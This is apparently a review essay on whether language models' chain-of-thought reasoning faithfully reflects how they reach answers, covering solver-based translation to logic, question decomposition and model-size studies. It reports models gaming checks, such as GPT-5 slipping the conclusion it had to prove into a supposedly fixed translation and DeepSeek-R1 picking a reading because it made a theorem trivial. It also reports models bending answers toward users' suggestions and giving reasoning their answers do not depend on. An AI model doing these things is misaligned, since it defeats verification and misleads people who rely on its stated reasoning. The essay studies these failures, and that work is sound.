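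Both succeeded on only 7 of the 203 FOLIO problems for each model, and most of those problems had contradictory premises or other errors. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough made no significant difference. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. This is fairly encouraging for solver methods, although the check would miss a model that mistranslated a problem in only one direction.

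The results were worse when the model first fixed its translation and then wrote the proof in a separate call. GPT-5 added assumptions to the supposedly fixed translation 107 times in 909 runs. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these cases, and in 59 the added assumption was the conclusion GPT-5 was meant to prove. It tended to do this after earlier attempts had failed. A simple comparison of the two stages catches the additions.

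DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the locked translation, but the translation was sometimes wrong from the start. One problem depended on the difference between winning at a place and winning at an event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", used that reading, and proved the statement true. Comparing the stages could not detect this error because the translation never changed. Another language model, used as a judge, also missed some errors of this kind, including one where DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

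Separating translation from proof did not stop unfaithful translations, and it also lowered accuracy among the outputs that Lean accepted, by 13 to 15 points for GPT-5 and 5 to 10 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Catching mistranslations

Although checking that a formula is grammatical is now routine, checking that it means the same as the original sentence is still an open challenge, according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a formula can run and get a valid verdict even though it leaves out a requirement or reverses an "if". The paper trains models to judge whether a translation is accurate, since a bad translation can get the same verdict from the solver as a good one.

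*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates the formula back into English, translates that English into a formula again, and has a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the translation step that lost the meaning and redoes it. This method doesn't need a correct formula to compare against. But if the model misreads a sentence and carries the misreading through the round trip, the two formulas will match even though both are wrong.

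Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, try to get good answers out of imperfect translations. Their system, SSR, replaces one garbled formula with a blank that says nothing, and falls back on chain of thought if there are more. When the translated facts contradict each other, it keeps the consistent subset with the greatest total weight. The weight of a fact φ is

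w(φ) = exp(−H(φ))

where H(φ) measures how uncertain the model was, per token, when it wrote that fact. If several answers remain possible, the solver looks for a missing fact that would settle the matter, and asks the language model whether the problem or common sense supports it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, most of the measured benefit came from the simple filter. Removing the filter cut accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 48.0%, while giving all facts equal weight lowered it by only half a point. The fallback handled 106 of the 199 FOLIO problems.

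These repairs somewhat weaken the original guarantee. When the solver queries the model about a missing fact, a "yes" decides the answer, so a model that already favors an answer can again steer the result toward it. Wang and colleagues also checked how often SSR could produce a reasoning chain with every step justified. With GPT-5.4 on FOLIO, it gave the right answer 78.1% of the time but a fully correct chain at most 42.2% of the time.

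### Solvers against stronger models

A solver helps less when a model already makes few mistakes. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o scored 94.6% on GSM8K with a chain of thought and at most 87.7% when it wrote programs without a worked example. Codex had gained 9 points from programs on the same benchmark. The prompts differed, and GPT-4 reached 95.0% with Faithful CoT, so using a solver may not have to lower accuracy, but these models have little room to improve on GSM8K.

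On logic-grid puzzles, where the solver has to try many combinations and backtrack, programs raised accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7%. On school science questions, they lowered it from 81.8% to 27.4%, largely because the questions depend on meanings the text doesn't state. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem states nearly all the information needed to solve it and requires a lot of searching.

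Unstated assumptions can make a faithful method less accurate even when its translation is good. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports a consistent trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy in legal reasoning. The language models scored higher because they filled gaps with unstated assumptions, while the solver often answered that the conclusion did not follow. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, noticed something similar on FOLIO, where an ordinary chain of thought used the outside fact that the tennis player Djokovic is a famous athlete. Whether the solver's lower accuracy is a drawback of faithfulness or a flaw in the benchmark depends on whether the task was to reason only from the text. Legal readers may well want those assumptions, but they would also want them written down.

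A solver's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that picks one of four solvers for each problem. With GPT-4o, it scored 92.1% on a mixed test, against 75.1% for the best method without a solver. But the paper's chain-of-thought baseline scored at most 52.5% on ProofWriter, while Wang and colleagues got 74.0% from the same model on a sample from the same collection. Much of the apparent advantage may therefore come from weak prompting. On FOLIO, the solver system scored 6.9 points lower than direct prompting. With Qwen2.5-7B, which could rarely write valid formulas, it scored 12.6% on the mixed test, compared with 60.8% for chain-of-thought prompting.

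The most recent comparison, by Wang and colleagues, includes DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought (%) | DeepSeek-R1, Logic-LM (%) | DeepSeek-R1, SSR (%) | GPT-5.4, chain of thought (%) | GPT-5.4, Logic-LM (%) | GPT-5.4, SSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 96.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 72.5 | 89.0 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
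| FOLIO | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| LogicalDeduction | 84.0 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

*Accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments, on 200 problems per test.*

The solver seems to do better nearly everywhere, but the experimenters limited every output to 1,000 tokens. That is enough for a set of formulas but far too little for a reasoning model, which may write many thousands of tokens on a hard problem. GPT-5.4's chain-of-thought score on LogicalDeduction is only about a point above what Pan and colleagues got from GPT-4 in 2023, which suggests something was holding it back. The table shows that solvers help when the model has to be brief, but not whether they still help a strong reasoning model that can use as many tokens as it needs.

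## July 2023: question decomposition and the first measured cost

Solvers did badly on questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which depend on general knowledge and are hard to turn into formulas. Question decomposition needs no formulas, because the subquestions and their answers stay in plain language. In July 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, tested two forms of it. Earlier researchers had mostly argued that their methods were faithful because of how the methods were built. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the same faithfulness tests on decomposition and on ordinary chain of thought, and measured accuracy on the same questions, so readers can work out how much accuracy was lost for the extra faithfulness.

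### Two ways to split a question

One of the paper's example questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model first breaks the question into two subquestions, when The Shins formed and when Paramore formed. It then answers each in a fresh context that contains nothing else about the problem, and gets 1996 and 2004. In a last call, it receives the original question, the subquestions and their answers, and picks "yes".

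Some subquestions depend on earlier answers. To find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer, the model writes a subquestion about who the player's wife is, with a placeholder for his name. After a separate call returns "LeBron James", the model fills in the name and submits the completed subquestion. It repeats this until it has no more subquestions.

If q is the question, qᵢ a subquestion and aᵢ its answer, then

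aᵢ = answer(qᵢ)

a = combine(q, q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ)

Chain-of-thought decomposition keeps the second line but changes the first to

aᵢ = answer(q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ)

because the model writes and answers all the subquestions in one continuous text that starts with the original question.

For the two bands, both methods produce the same subquestions and dates, but they differ in what the model could see when it wrote "2004". If the user had mentioned thinking that Paramore was the older band, a model writing one continuous text could give Paramore a date that fits that belief, just as it could write a convenient density for a pear. In the isolated call, the model sees no sign that anyone is comparing two bands. Selection-Inference likewise left the question out of its inference call.

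How well the isolation works depends on the subquestions. In one worked example from the researchers' prompt, the question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion has the same wording. The fresh context then contains the whole question, and the trace contains an answer but no reasoning for it.

### The loss in accuracy

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one chat model, built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. For each output, they sampled five candidates and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict which response people would prefer.

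| Test | Direct answer after examples (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Chain-of-thought decomposition (%) | Factored decomposition (%) | Loss, factored against chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 4.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 3.4 |
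| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 4.2 |

*Accuracy in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment.*

The 4.2-point loss can also be expressed as a share of what reasoning gains. A chain of thought beats direct answering by 6.3 points and factored decomposition beats it by 2.1, so factored decomposition keeps

(81.8 − 79.7) ÷ (86.0 − 79.7) = 2.1 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 1/3

of the gain. Losing 4.2 points sounds minor and losing two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning sounds serious, but they are the same result.

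The share of the gain that factored decomposition keeps varies a lot between tests. It is 58% on HotpotQA and half on StrategyQA, the two tests whose questions divide most naturally into subquestions, and 15% on TruthfulQA. On OpenBookQA, the method does worse than answering directly. The loss in points is similar on all four tests, so the share varies mainly because the size of the gain does.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. A score p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1 point for these averages over 1,200 questions. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 1.5 points, and a difference should be at least twice that to be reasonably safe. The 4.2-point loss and the 6.3-point gain from a chain of thought are large enough. Factored decomposition's 2.1-point lead over direct answering is not, and neither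 is the 0.4-point difference between the chain of thought and chain-of-thought decomposition. The estimate that factored decomposition keeps one third of the chain-of-thought gain is therefore very rough, and the true share could plausibly be anything from nothing to about three-quarters.

This calculation treats the scores as independent. All the methods answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than that.

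With 300 questions, the standard error of a difference rises to about 3 points. None of the four losses is convincing on its own, although the one on OpenBookQA comes close. Together they are stronger evidence because all four differences are in the same direction.

The loss may also be slightly understated. Every method that used worked examples built them from the same 14 questions. The researchers had chosen those questions for factored decomposition and added to them as they found and fixed its failures, so any advantage from this would have gone to factored decomposition.

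### The gain in reliance

The researchers adapted both of Lanham and colleagues' tests of reliance, cutting the reasoning short and inserting a mistake.

| Method | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | HotpotQA (%) | StrategyQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 10.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 11.7 | 28.7 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 16.1 | 30.9 |
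| Factored decomposition | 20.5 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 23.3 | 33.7 |

*Reliance on the written steps. The last four columns divide the effect of inserted mistakes by test.*

The truncation score is again the area over the curve, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The increases are much too large to be due to chance, except for the 0.9 points between the first two truncation scores, which is too small to support a conclusion.

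The two tests differ on which change raised reliance. In the inserted-mistakes test, most of the increase came from writing the reasoning as subquestions and answers, which raised reliance from 9.6% to 28.7% and barely lowered accuracy. Isolating the subquestions added another 4.9 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. In the truncation test, the question-and-answer format had almost no effect, and nearly all of the increase came from isolation, the step that lowered accuracy more.

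The first test's results should be treated with caution because the researchers inserted mistakes differently for each method. For a chain of thought, they had the model alter one statement, which might be a side remark. For the decompositions, they had it give a wrong answer to a subquestion, which the final answer is likely to depend on. For example, when the model wrote that spiders do not eat the pests found on eggplants, its answer on whether spiders help eggplant farmers flipped to "no". When an ordinary chain of thought included the false statement that the full moon turns people into werewolves, the model went on to write that nothing special happens and chose the same answer as before.

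The prompts also differed at the last step, where only factored decomposition included an instruction to treat the answers to the subquestions as certainly correct and "defer to them entirely". Some of the extra reliance may come from this instruction and not from the isolation. Such an instruction is a legitimate way to make an answer depend on the steps, but it could be tried without separate contexts.

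Even with factored decomposition, which had the highest figure, the answer often did not depend on the reasoning. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but the answer changed only about half that often.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

All the accuracy figures so far come from neutral prompts. When the user says that a wrong option seems correct, accuracy falls by 21.3 points for chain of thought, 29.1 for chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition, which was 4.2 points behind chain of thought on neutral prompts, is then 7.9 points ahead, a gap of about four standard errors.

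| Test | Direct answer after examples (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Chain-of-thought decomposition (%) | Factored decomposition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.7 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 77.7 |
| StrategyQA | 53.0 | 50.3 | 47.3 | 71.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.7 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 63.7 |
| Average | 63.1 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 72.6 |

*Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. The paper's chart prints 57.3 for chain-of-thought decomposition on StrategyQA, but only 47.3 fits the printed drop and average.*

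The breakdown in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' appendix shows that the reversal comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and StrategyQA. Every question in those two sets has only two options, so a wrong suggestion names the only wrong answer. Without worked examples or reasoning, the model's accuracy on both fell to about 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers say the two-option format probably skews these results. On OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, factored decomposition scores about the same as chain of thought, and answering directly after worked examples scores highest.

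In this experiment every question carried a wrong suggestion. If only a share s of questions did and the rest were neutral, the chain of thought would average 86.0 − 21.3s and factored decomposition 81.8 − 9.2s. The two are equal when

s = 4.2 ÷ (21.3 − 9.2) ≈ 0.35

so factored decomposition would be more accurate overall only if more than about a third of questions came with a wrong suggestion. For OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA alone, the break-even share is about 86%. Users are also often right, and a method that shields the model from their suggestions would then give up some correct answers. So the reversal is a good reason to use factored decomposition where someone may be trying to mislead the model, and a weaker one for ordinary use.

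Chain-of-thought decomposition did worst of the three reasoning methods, although it had looked much more faithful than chain of thought in the test with inserted mistakes. A model can rely heavily on its subanswers and still let the suggestion influence them. This would be expected if the model sees the suggestion while writing every subanswer.

Factored decomposition does not completely remove the suggestion's influence either. The call that writes the subquestions and the call that picks the final answer both include the question, and the remaining 9.2-point drop could come from either call.

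This reversal did not occur when the researchers planted a different influence. They arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always A, then tested questions with other correct options. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for chain of thought and 2.8 points for chain-of-thought decomposition. It rose by 2.1 points for factored decomposition, an increase the researchers attributed to noise.

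They also tried a less direct form of influence, in which users describe their own views before asking a question about philosophy, politics or language research. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of answers went against the user's view, compared with 4.7% for the chain of thought. (A model that ignored the user would reach 50%.) The researchers did not count this as a gain in faithfulness, because the model had reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear and so had disclosed the influence. With factored decomposition, it probably resisted more often only because its subquestions did not carry the user's views into the isolated calls, and useful information can be lost in the same way.

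### The composite score

The paper's opening chart plots accuracy against a single faithfulness score. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the result a Pareto curve, meaning that no method on it beats another on both accuracy and faithfulness. The faithfulness score is the average of three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the truncation score, the share of answers that a mistake changed, and the average change in accuracy under the two planted influences.

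The paper does not report the rescaled values. If rescaling means giving the worst of the three methods 0 on each measure and the best 1, the values are as follows.

| Method | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Planted influence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Factored decomposition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

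*A reconstruction of the composite score under one reading of the method.*

On this reading, a score of 1 means that factored decomposition beat the two other methods on every measure. It would still score 1 if the model had ignored nine-tenths of its reasoning, as long as the model ignored even more under the other two methods. Adding a fourth method could also change the scores of the first three, even if their results stayed the same.

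The order of the lower two methods depends on how the measures are weighted. Chain-of-thought decomposition ranks above ordinary chain of thought because two of the three measures test reliance. If the measure of planted influences counted for slightly more than half of the total, ordinary chain of thought would rank higher. The researchers say they have no view on which measure matters most and averaged the three for simplicity.

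The third measure is itself a change in accuracy, so the chart's horizontal axis partly measures accuracy under misleading prompts. The vertical axis measures accuracy under neutral prompts. One could also read the results as a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness.

Factored decomposition still belongs at the faithful end of the curve, since it led on all three measures. The curve between the other two methods is much less certain, because their accuracy differs by only 0.4 points, well within chance, and which of them is more faithful depends on the test.

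### Subquestions that lack context

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe a few ways factored decomposition goes wrong. Sometimes the model writes a subquestion that can't be understood without the original question. The model answering it in isolation can't tell who "the teacher" is, for example, and the prompt allows it to reply "Unknown". The model writing the subquestions may then ask for the same thing again, no more clearly, and fail again. The prompt includes long instructions for avoiding this, which call for quoting whole passages if necessary. But quoting more of the original question makes the answer to the subquestion less isolated.

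The subanswers can also support different answers. One of the paper's sample questions is when you should watch out for vampires, and one option is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. In isolated calls, the model answered that vampires do not exist in folklore, that they are active at night, and finally that the time to watch out is during a new moon. It then chose "in dark places", which none of the subanswers had mentioned, so the written steps do not explain its choice. In other such cases the model picks the right answer, and the accuracy figures count it as a success.

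The paper does not report how often each failure occurs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 4.2 points comes from badly written subquestions and how much from isolation itself. Better prompts or training might fix the first problem.

### Newer models and the suggestion that training could help

The researchers did not regard the loss as permanent, and suggested that training a model to answer questions by decomposing them might produce a method more faithful and more accurate than those they tested. A post announcing the results, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, states "very low confidence" that the loss would generalize, and says that training for faithfulness should improve on the results from prompting alone.

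No one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment on a model from 2025 or later, but two papers from 2026 cover parts of it. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of nine models on 1,433 questions that combine several facts. They gave every model a correct, hand-checked list of subquestions. In one condition, the model answered the whole list in a single call, and in the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that contained neither the original question nor the other steps. The difference between the two conditions is roughly the accuracy lost by isolating the subquestions.

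| Model | Single call, change from direct answer (points) | Separate calls, change from direct answer (points) | Cost of separate calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 | −3.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +11.0 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11.5 | +11.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +11.9 | +9.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.7 | +14.1 | −3.4 |
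| Qwen3 8B | +9.9 | +7.2 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +10.1 | +5.5 | 4.6 |

*Averages over the six question sets in Madhwal and colleagues' experiment, counting each set equally.*

For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering each subquestion in a separate call lowers accuracy nearly as much as it did in 2023. A likely reason is that a wrong early answer goes into the next subquestion, and a call that sees only that subquestion has less chance of noticing the error. Bad phrasing cannot be the reason, because the subquestions were correct. For four of the other models, the loss in accuracy is close to zero or negative. The comparison is a little unfair to the separate calls, because Madhwal and colleagues gave the single-call condition worked examples from each question set.

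In the table, the open models did far better with any kind of decomposition than with a direct answer. GPT-5.1 has a different baseline because it reasons before it answers even without decomposition. It gained almost nothing from having the subquestions listed and lost 3.7 points when it had to answer them separately.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 open models, with up to 235 billion parameters, rely on their own intermediate answers. In one task, a model checks a claim by answering yes-or-no subquestions, and a fixed rule determines which verdict follows from the answers. On average, the models' verdicts agreed with their own subanswers 72% of the time. The experimenters then changed some subanswers so that the rule gave a different verdict, and asked again. The models' verdicts matched the subanswers both before and after the change only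 49% of the time.

Falcon-3 3B, a small model, followed the edited subanswers 85% of the time, while Qwen3-235B, the largest, followed them only 12% of the time. The models could usually judge the claims without any subquestions, averaging 82% accuracy, so they had little need for the subanswers. This setup is closer to chain-of-thought decomposition than to factored decomposition, since the model can see the claim throughout. The results suggest that writing reasoning as subquestions and answers does not reliably make newer models depend on it.

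Somov and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Stronger instructions to follow the intermediate answers helped only a little, which makes it less likely that the instruction to "defer to them entirely" explains much of the 2023 result, although the models are different. Having a program carry out the last step closed most of the gap, as in solver execution. Training the models to prefer verdicts that followed the edited answers also helped substantially, which supports the 2023 suggestion that training can make a model rely more on its subanswers. Testing the other part of that suggestion, that this can be done without losing accuracy, requires a comparison with an ordinary chain of thought on unaltered questions.

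## 2023 to 2024: whether larger models rely less on their stated reasoning

The largest model that Somov and colleagues tested followed its edited subanswers much less often than a small one did. Lanham and colleagues had already looked for a link between size and reliance in July 2023, in the paper that introduced the truncation and inserted-mistake tests. On some tests, the answers of their 175-billion-parameter model mostly did not depend on its stated steps, and they wanted to know whether a model of another size would rely on its own. If one did, people who needed to trust the reasoning, in medicine for example, could choose that model.

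They expected smaller models to rely more on their reasoning steps. A large model may be able to predict the answer confidently before it writes anything, so the steps would have little effect on the answer.

### From 810 million to 175 billion parameters

The experiment used one family of Anthropic models, with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, and the same eight multiple-choice tests as before. To save computation, the researchers did not repeat the full truncation and mistake tests at every size. They measured only the same-answer rate, S:

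S = questions with the same answer with and without steps ÷ all questions

A high S means low reliance on the stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues justified the shortcut by noting that S predicts the results of the fuller tests well, including the ranking of the eight tests. But that ranking comes from the 175B model, so it doesn't show that S tracks the fuller tests across model sizes.

On seven of the eight tests, the 13B model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175B model did. On most tests, reliance on the reasoning fell steadily from 13B to 175B. On every test except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13B model relied on its reasoning more than any smaller or larger model, so a plot of S against model size is roughly V-shaped, with its lowest point at 13B.

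The researchers suspected that models with fewer than 13B parameters were not yet capable enough to use a chain of thought, since these models gained little or no accuracy from one. On four of the tests, the model that gained the most accuracy from its reasoning steps also relied on them most.

They then tried addition, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write out the total instead of choosing an option. Given eight two-digit numbers, the 175B model added them in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then added those to get 492. The two smallest models often failed to give an integer, so the researchers left them out. Among the rest, S rose with model size on every version of the task, and each model had a higher S on easier sums.

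From these results, Lanham and colleagues inferred that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. Someone who wants faithful reasoning may therefore have to use a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. They would lose accuracy by giving up the better model, rather than by restricting what a model can see, as factored decomposition does.

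The addition results also support a less discouraging view, because reliance depended on how hard the problem was for the model. People tend to give larger models harder problems, so a larger model might rely on its steps as much in actual use as a smaller one does, even if it relies on them less when both are given the same problems.

### The same pattern in open models

In 2024, Bentham and colleagues tested whether the result held for language models in general. They could not rerun the original experiment because Anthropic did not offer its models in a range of sizes, so they used three open families: Llama 2 with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, six Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, and Flan-T5 from 77M to 11.3B together with the related 20B Flan-UL2. They closely followed the original's eight tests and prompts.

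S rose with size in Llama 2, as it had in Anthropic's models above 13B. In Pythia, S fell with size up to 1B and then rose. Flan-T5 showed no clear trend, though S was higher once the researchers included Flan-UL2. If models rely on their steps most at a particular size, that size is evidently not 13B for every family.

The Pythia result only weakly supports the original explanation. Even the largest Pythia model did about as well as random guessing on most of the tests, so its rise in S cannot come from having learned to answer without steps. The Flan-T5 results may contain an error. For ARC Easy with the options in their original order, the paper's tables list identical accuracies and identical same-answer rates for the 77M, 2.85B and 11.3B models. The accuracy of all three is near chance, while the 783M model scores above 50%.

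Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition test with Llama 2, using 2,000 problems of each type. The 13B model had the lowest S for both two-digit and three-digit sums. They had expected S to start rising at a smaller model size on the easier sums, but with only three models to compare, they could easily have missed such a shift.

### A preference for certain letters

The researchers suspected that small models often repeated an answer because they were biased toward its letter. Their slides illustrate this with the question about Huhulians and their televisions. In one version, the correct answer, 7.2%, is option D. In another, the options are reordered and D is 4.67%. A model that answers D both times has ignored the content of the options. It will probably also answer D both with and without a chain of thought, and S will count this as a lack of reliance on the steps.

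*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that 20 models favored certain option letters, such as A, when answering multiple-choice questions, and that asking for a chain of thought did little to remove this preference.

To correct for the preference, Bentham and colleagues had each model answer without steps, shuffled the options, and had it answer without steps again. They then divided S by the share of questions on which the letter stayed the same:

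N = questions with the same letter before and after shuffling ÷ all questions

normalized score = S ÷ N

Suppose each of two models gives the same answer with and without reasoning steps on 90% of four-option questions. The first nearly always answers A, and chooses the same letter on 90% of questions after the options are shuffled. The second usually chooses based on the content of the options, and repeats its letter on 30%.

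| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer rate, S | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same letter after shuffling, N | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Normalized score, S ÷ N | 1.0 | 3.0 |

*An invented example of the normalized score.*

The two models have the same raw score, which would mean that they rely equally little on their stated reasoning. The normalized score adjusts for the first model's letter preference as the explanation for its unchanged answers, so only the second model counts as having largely ignored its reasoning steps.

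The paper's tables contain a similar pair of real models. With ARC Easy's options in their original order, Pythia 160M and Llama 2 13B both have an S of 83%, although their accuracies are 25% and 83%, respectively. When the researchers reordered the options for the answer with steps and counted how often the model chose the same content, Pythia's rate fell to 23% and Llama's only to 75%.

| Model | Accuracy without steps (%) | S, same order (%) | S, different order (%) |
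|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 26 | 99 | 25 |
| Pythia 160M | 29 | 99 | 23 |
| Pythia 1B | 28 | 34 | 23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93 | 91 | 89 |

*Results of Bentham and colleagues on ARC Easy. In the first two columns of figures, the researchers had shuffled the options once and kept that order for both answers.*

The left side of the V is clear in the third column, where the smallest models almost never change their answer and the 1B model usually does. It disappears in the last column because all three Pythia models match their earlier answer about as often as a random guess would, but the rise across the Llama models remains.

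Bentham and colleagues then compared both scores with accuracy across their models and tests, using R², the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the raw score and 0.74 for the normalized score. The low value is what one would expect if the weakest and strongest models both have a high S, since a straight line fits a V badly. They doubt that the normalized score measures faithfulness, because it is so closely tied to accuracy, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning.

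### How much of the correlation comes from the formula

Some of the rise in R² could come from the divisor, N. On four-option questions, a model that answers correctly both before and after the options are shuffled repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, when the right answer happens to stay in the same position. High accuracy therefore requires a low N, although a low N can also come from guessing evenly among the letters.

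The size of this effect can be estimated. If a model's accuracy without steps is a, it must be right under both orders on at least 2a − 1 of the questions. With k options, this means that

N ≤ 1 − (2a − 1)(1 − 1/k)

The paper's tables don't list N, but the accuracies they list for ARC Easy imply that N is at most about 0.61 for Llama 2 7B, 0.48 for 13B and 0.35 for 70B. For Pythia 70M, N was probably close to 1, because its answers in the table look like those of a model that always picks the same letter. Bentham and colleagues also plotted how often each model repeats its letter after shuffling, and reported that this falls as models get larger.

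Dividing by N raises the scores of accurate models most. A model that always answers A and a model that always answers correctly both have an S of 1, but the first has a normalized score of 1 and the second has one of about 4. The maximum normalized score depends on the number of options and is about 5 on AQuA, where each question has five, so normalized scores from different tests are not quite on the same scale.

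The divisor is not the main source of the correlation, however. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, had no divisor and reported an R² of 0.91 between accuracy and the rate in the last column of the table above. That rate comes from changing the order of the options between the two answers. The published version gives an R² of 0.86 for this method, which the researchers moved to an appendix because an answer could change due to either the new order of the options or the presence of a chain of thought.

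Even without a divisor, the correlation is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model is right on a share a of the questions without steps and a share b with them, the two sets of correct answers have to overlap, and

S ≥ a + b − 1

Llama 2 70B got 92% of ARC Easy right without reasoning steps and 91% with them when the answer options were in different orders. Its S, the share of questions it answered the same way with and without steps, therefore had to be at least 83%, and was 89%. A model that was always right would have an S of 100% no matter how it reasoned. A model that guesses has an S of about 25% on four-option questions once its letter preference no longer helps. Accuracy therefore determines S when a model is always right or guessing, and S can show something different only when accuracy is between those extremes or is much higher with steps than without them.

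### Accuracy with steps and without them

Bentham and colleagues call unfaithfulness "disguised accuracy" in their paper's title, but accuracy can be measured with or without reasoning steps. If larger models change their answers less because they no longer need the steps, S should follow their accuracy without steps and should not rise merely because they do better with them. The tables let us compare Llama 2 7B and 70B on this point.

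| Test | Change in accuracy without steps (points) | Change in accuracy with steps (points) | Change in S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | −2 | +14 | +2 |
| MMLU | +6 | +14 | +2 |
| LogiQA | +9 | +7 | +8 |
| TruthfulQA | +16 | +16 | +18 |
| ARC Easy | +17 | +20 | +22 |
| OpenBookQA | +20 | +19 | +15 |
| HellaSwag | +21 | +14 | +18 |
| ARC Challenge | +22 | +23 | +23 |

*Change from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B, calculated from the results with the options in different orders.*

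On AQuA, the larger model is no better at answering directly, but much better when it writes out its reasoning. Its S is 24%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions. The pattern on MMLU is similar but weaker. On the other six tests, the larger model answers many more questions correctly without written reasoning, and S rises by a similar amount.

Some of these tests had only 250 to 500 questions, so each change could be off by several points. The researchers also ran the 70B model in compressed form to fit it on their hardware. Still, the pattern matches Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that large models can often answer without their steps. A strong correlation with accuracy is therefore not enough to discredit S as a measure of reliance, since reliance should fall when a model can answer directly. But the correlation does undermine the inference from low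 reliance to unfaithful reasoning.

### Three reasons for an unchanged answer

S does not distinguish between three possible reasons a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The steps may be a rationalization, the question may be easy enough for the model to solve with or without written steps, or the model may have a bias toward a particular answer letter.

Shuffling the answer options reveals when a model prefers certain letters. The addition problems have no options, so this preference can't affect them, and two totals of several digits are unlikely to match by chance. The rise in S with model size on addition must therefore come mostly from larger models doing the sums without writing out the steps.

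The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the size result in general may have this explanation. When a question is easy, the chain of thought and the answer can both come from the same earlier computation inside the model:

chain of thought ← actual reasoning → answer

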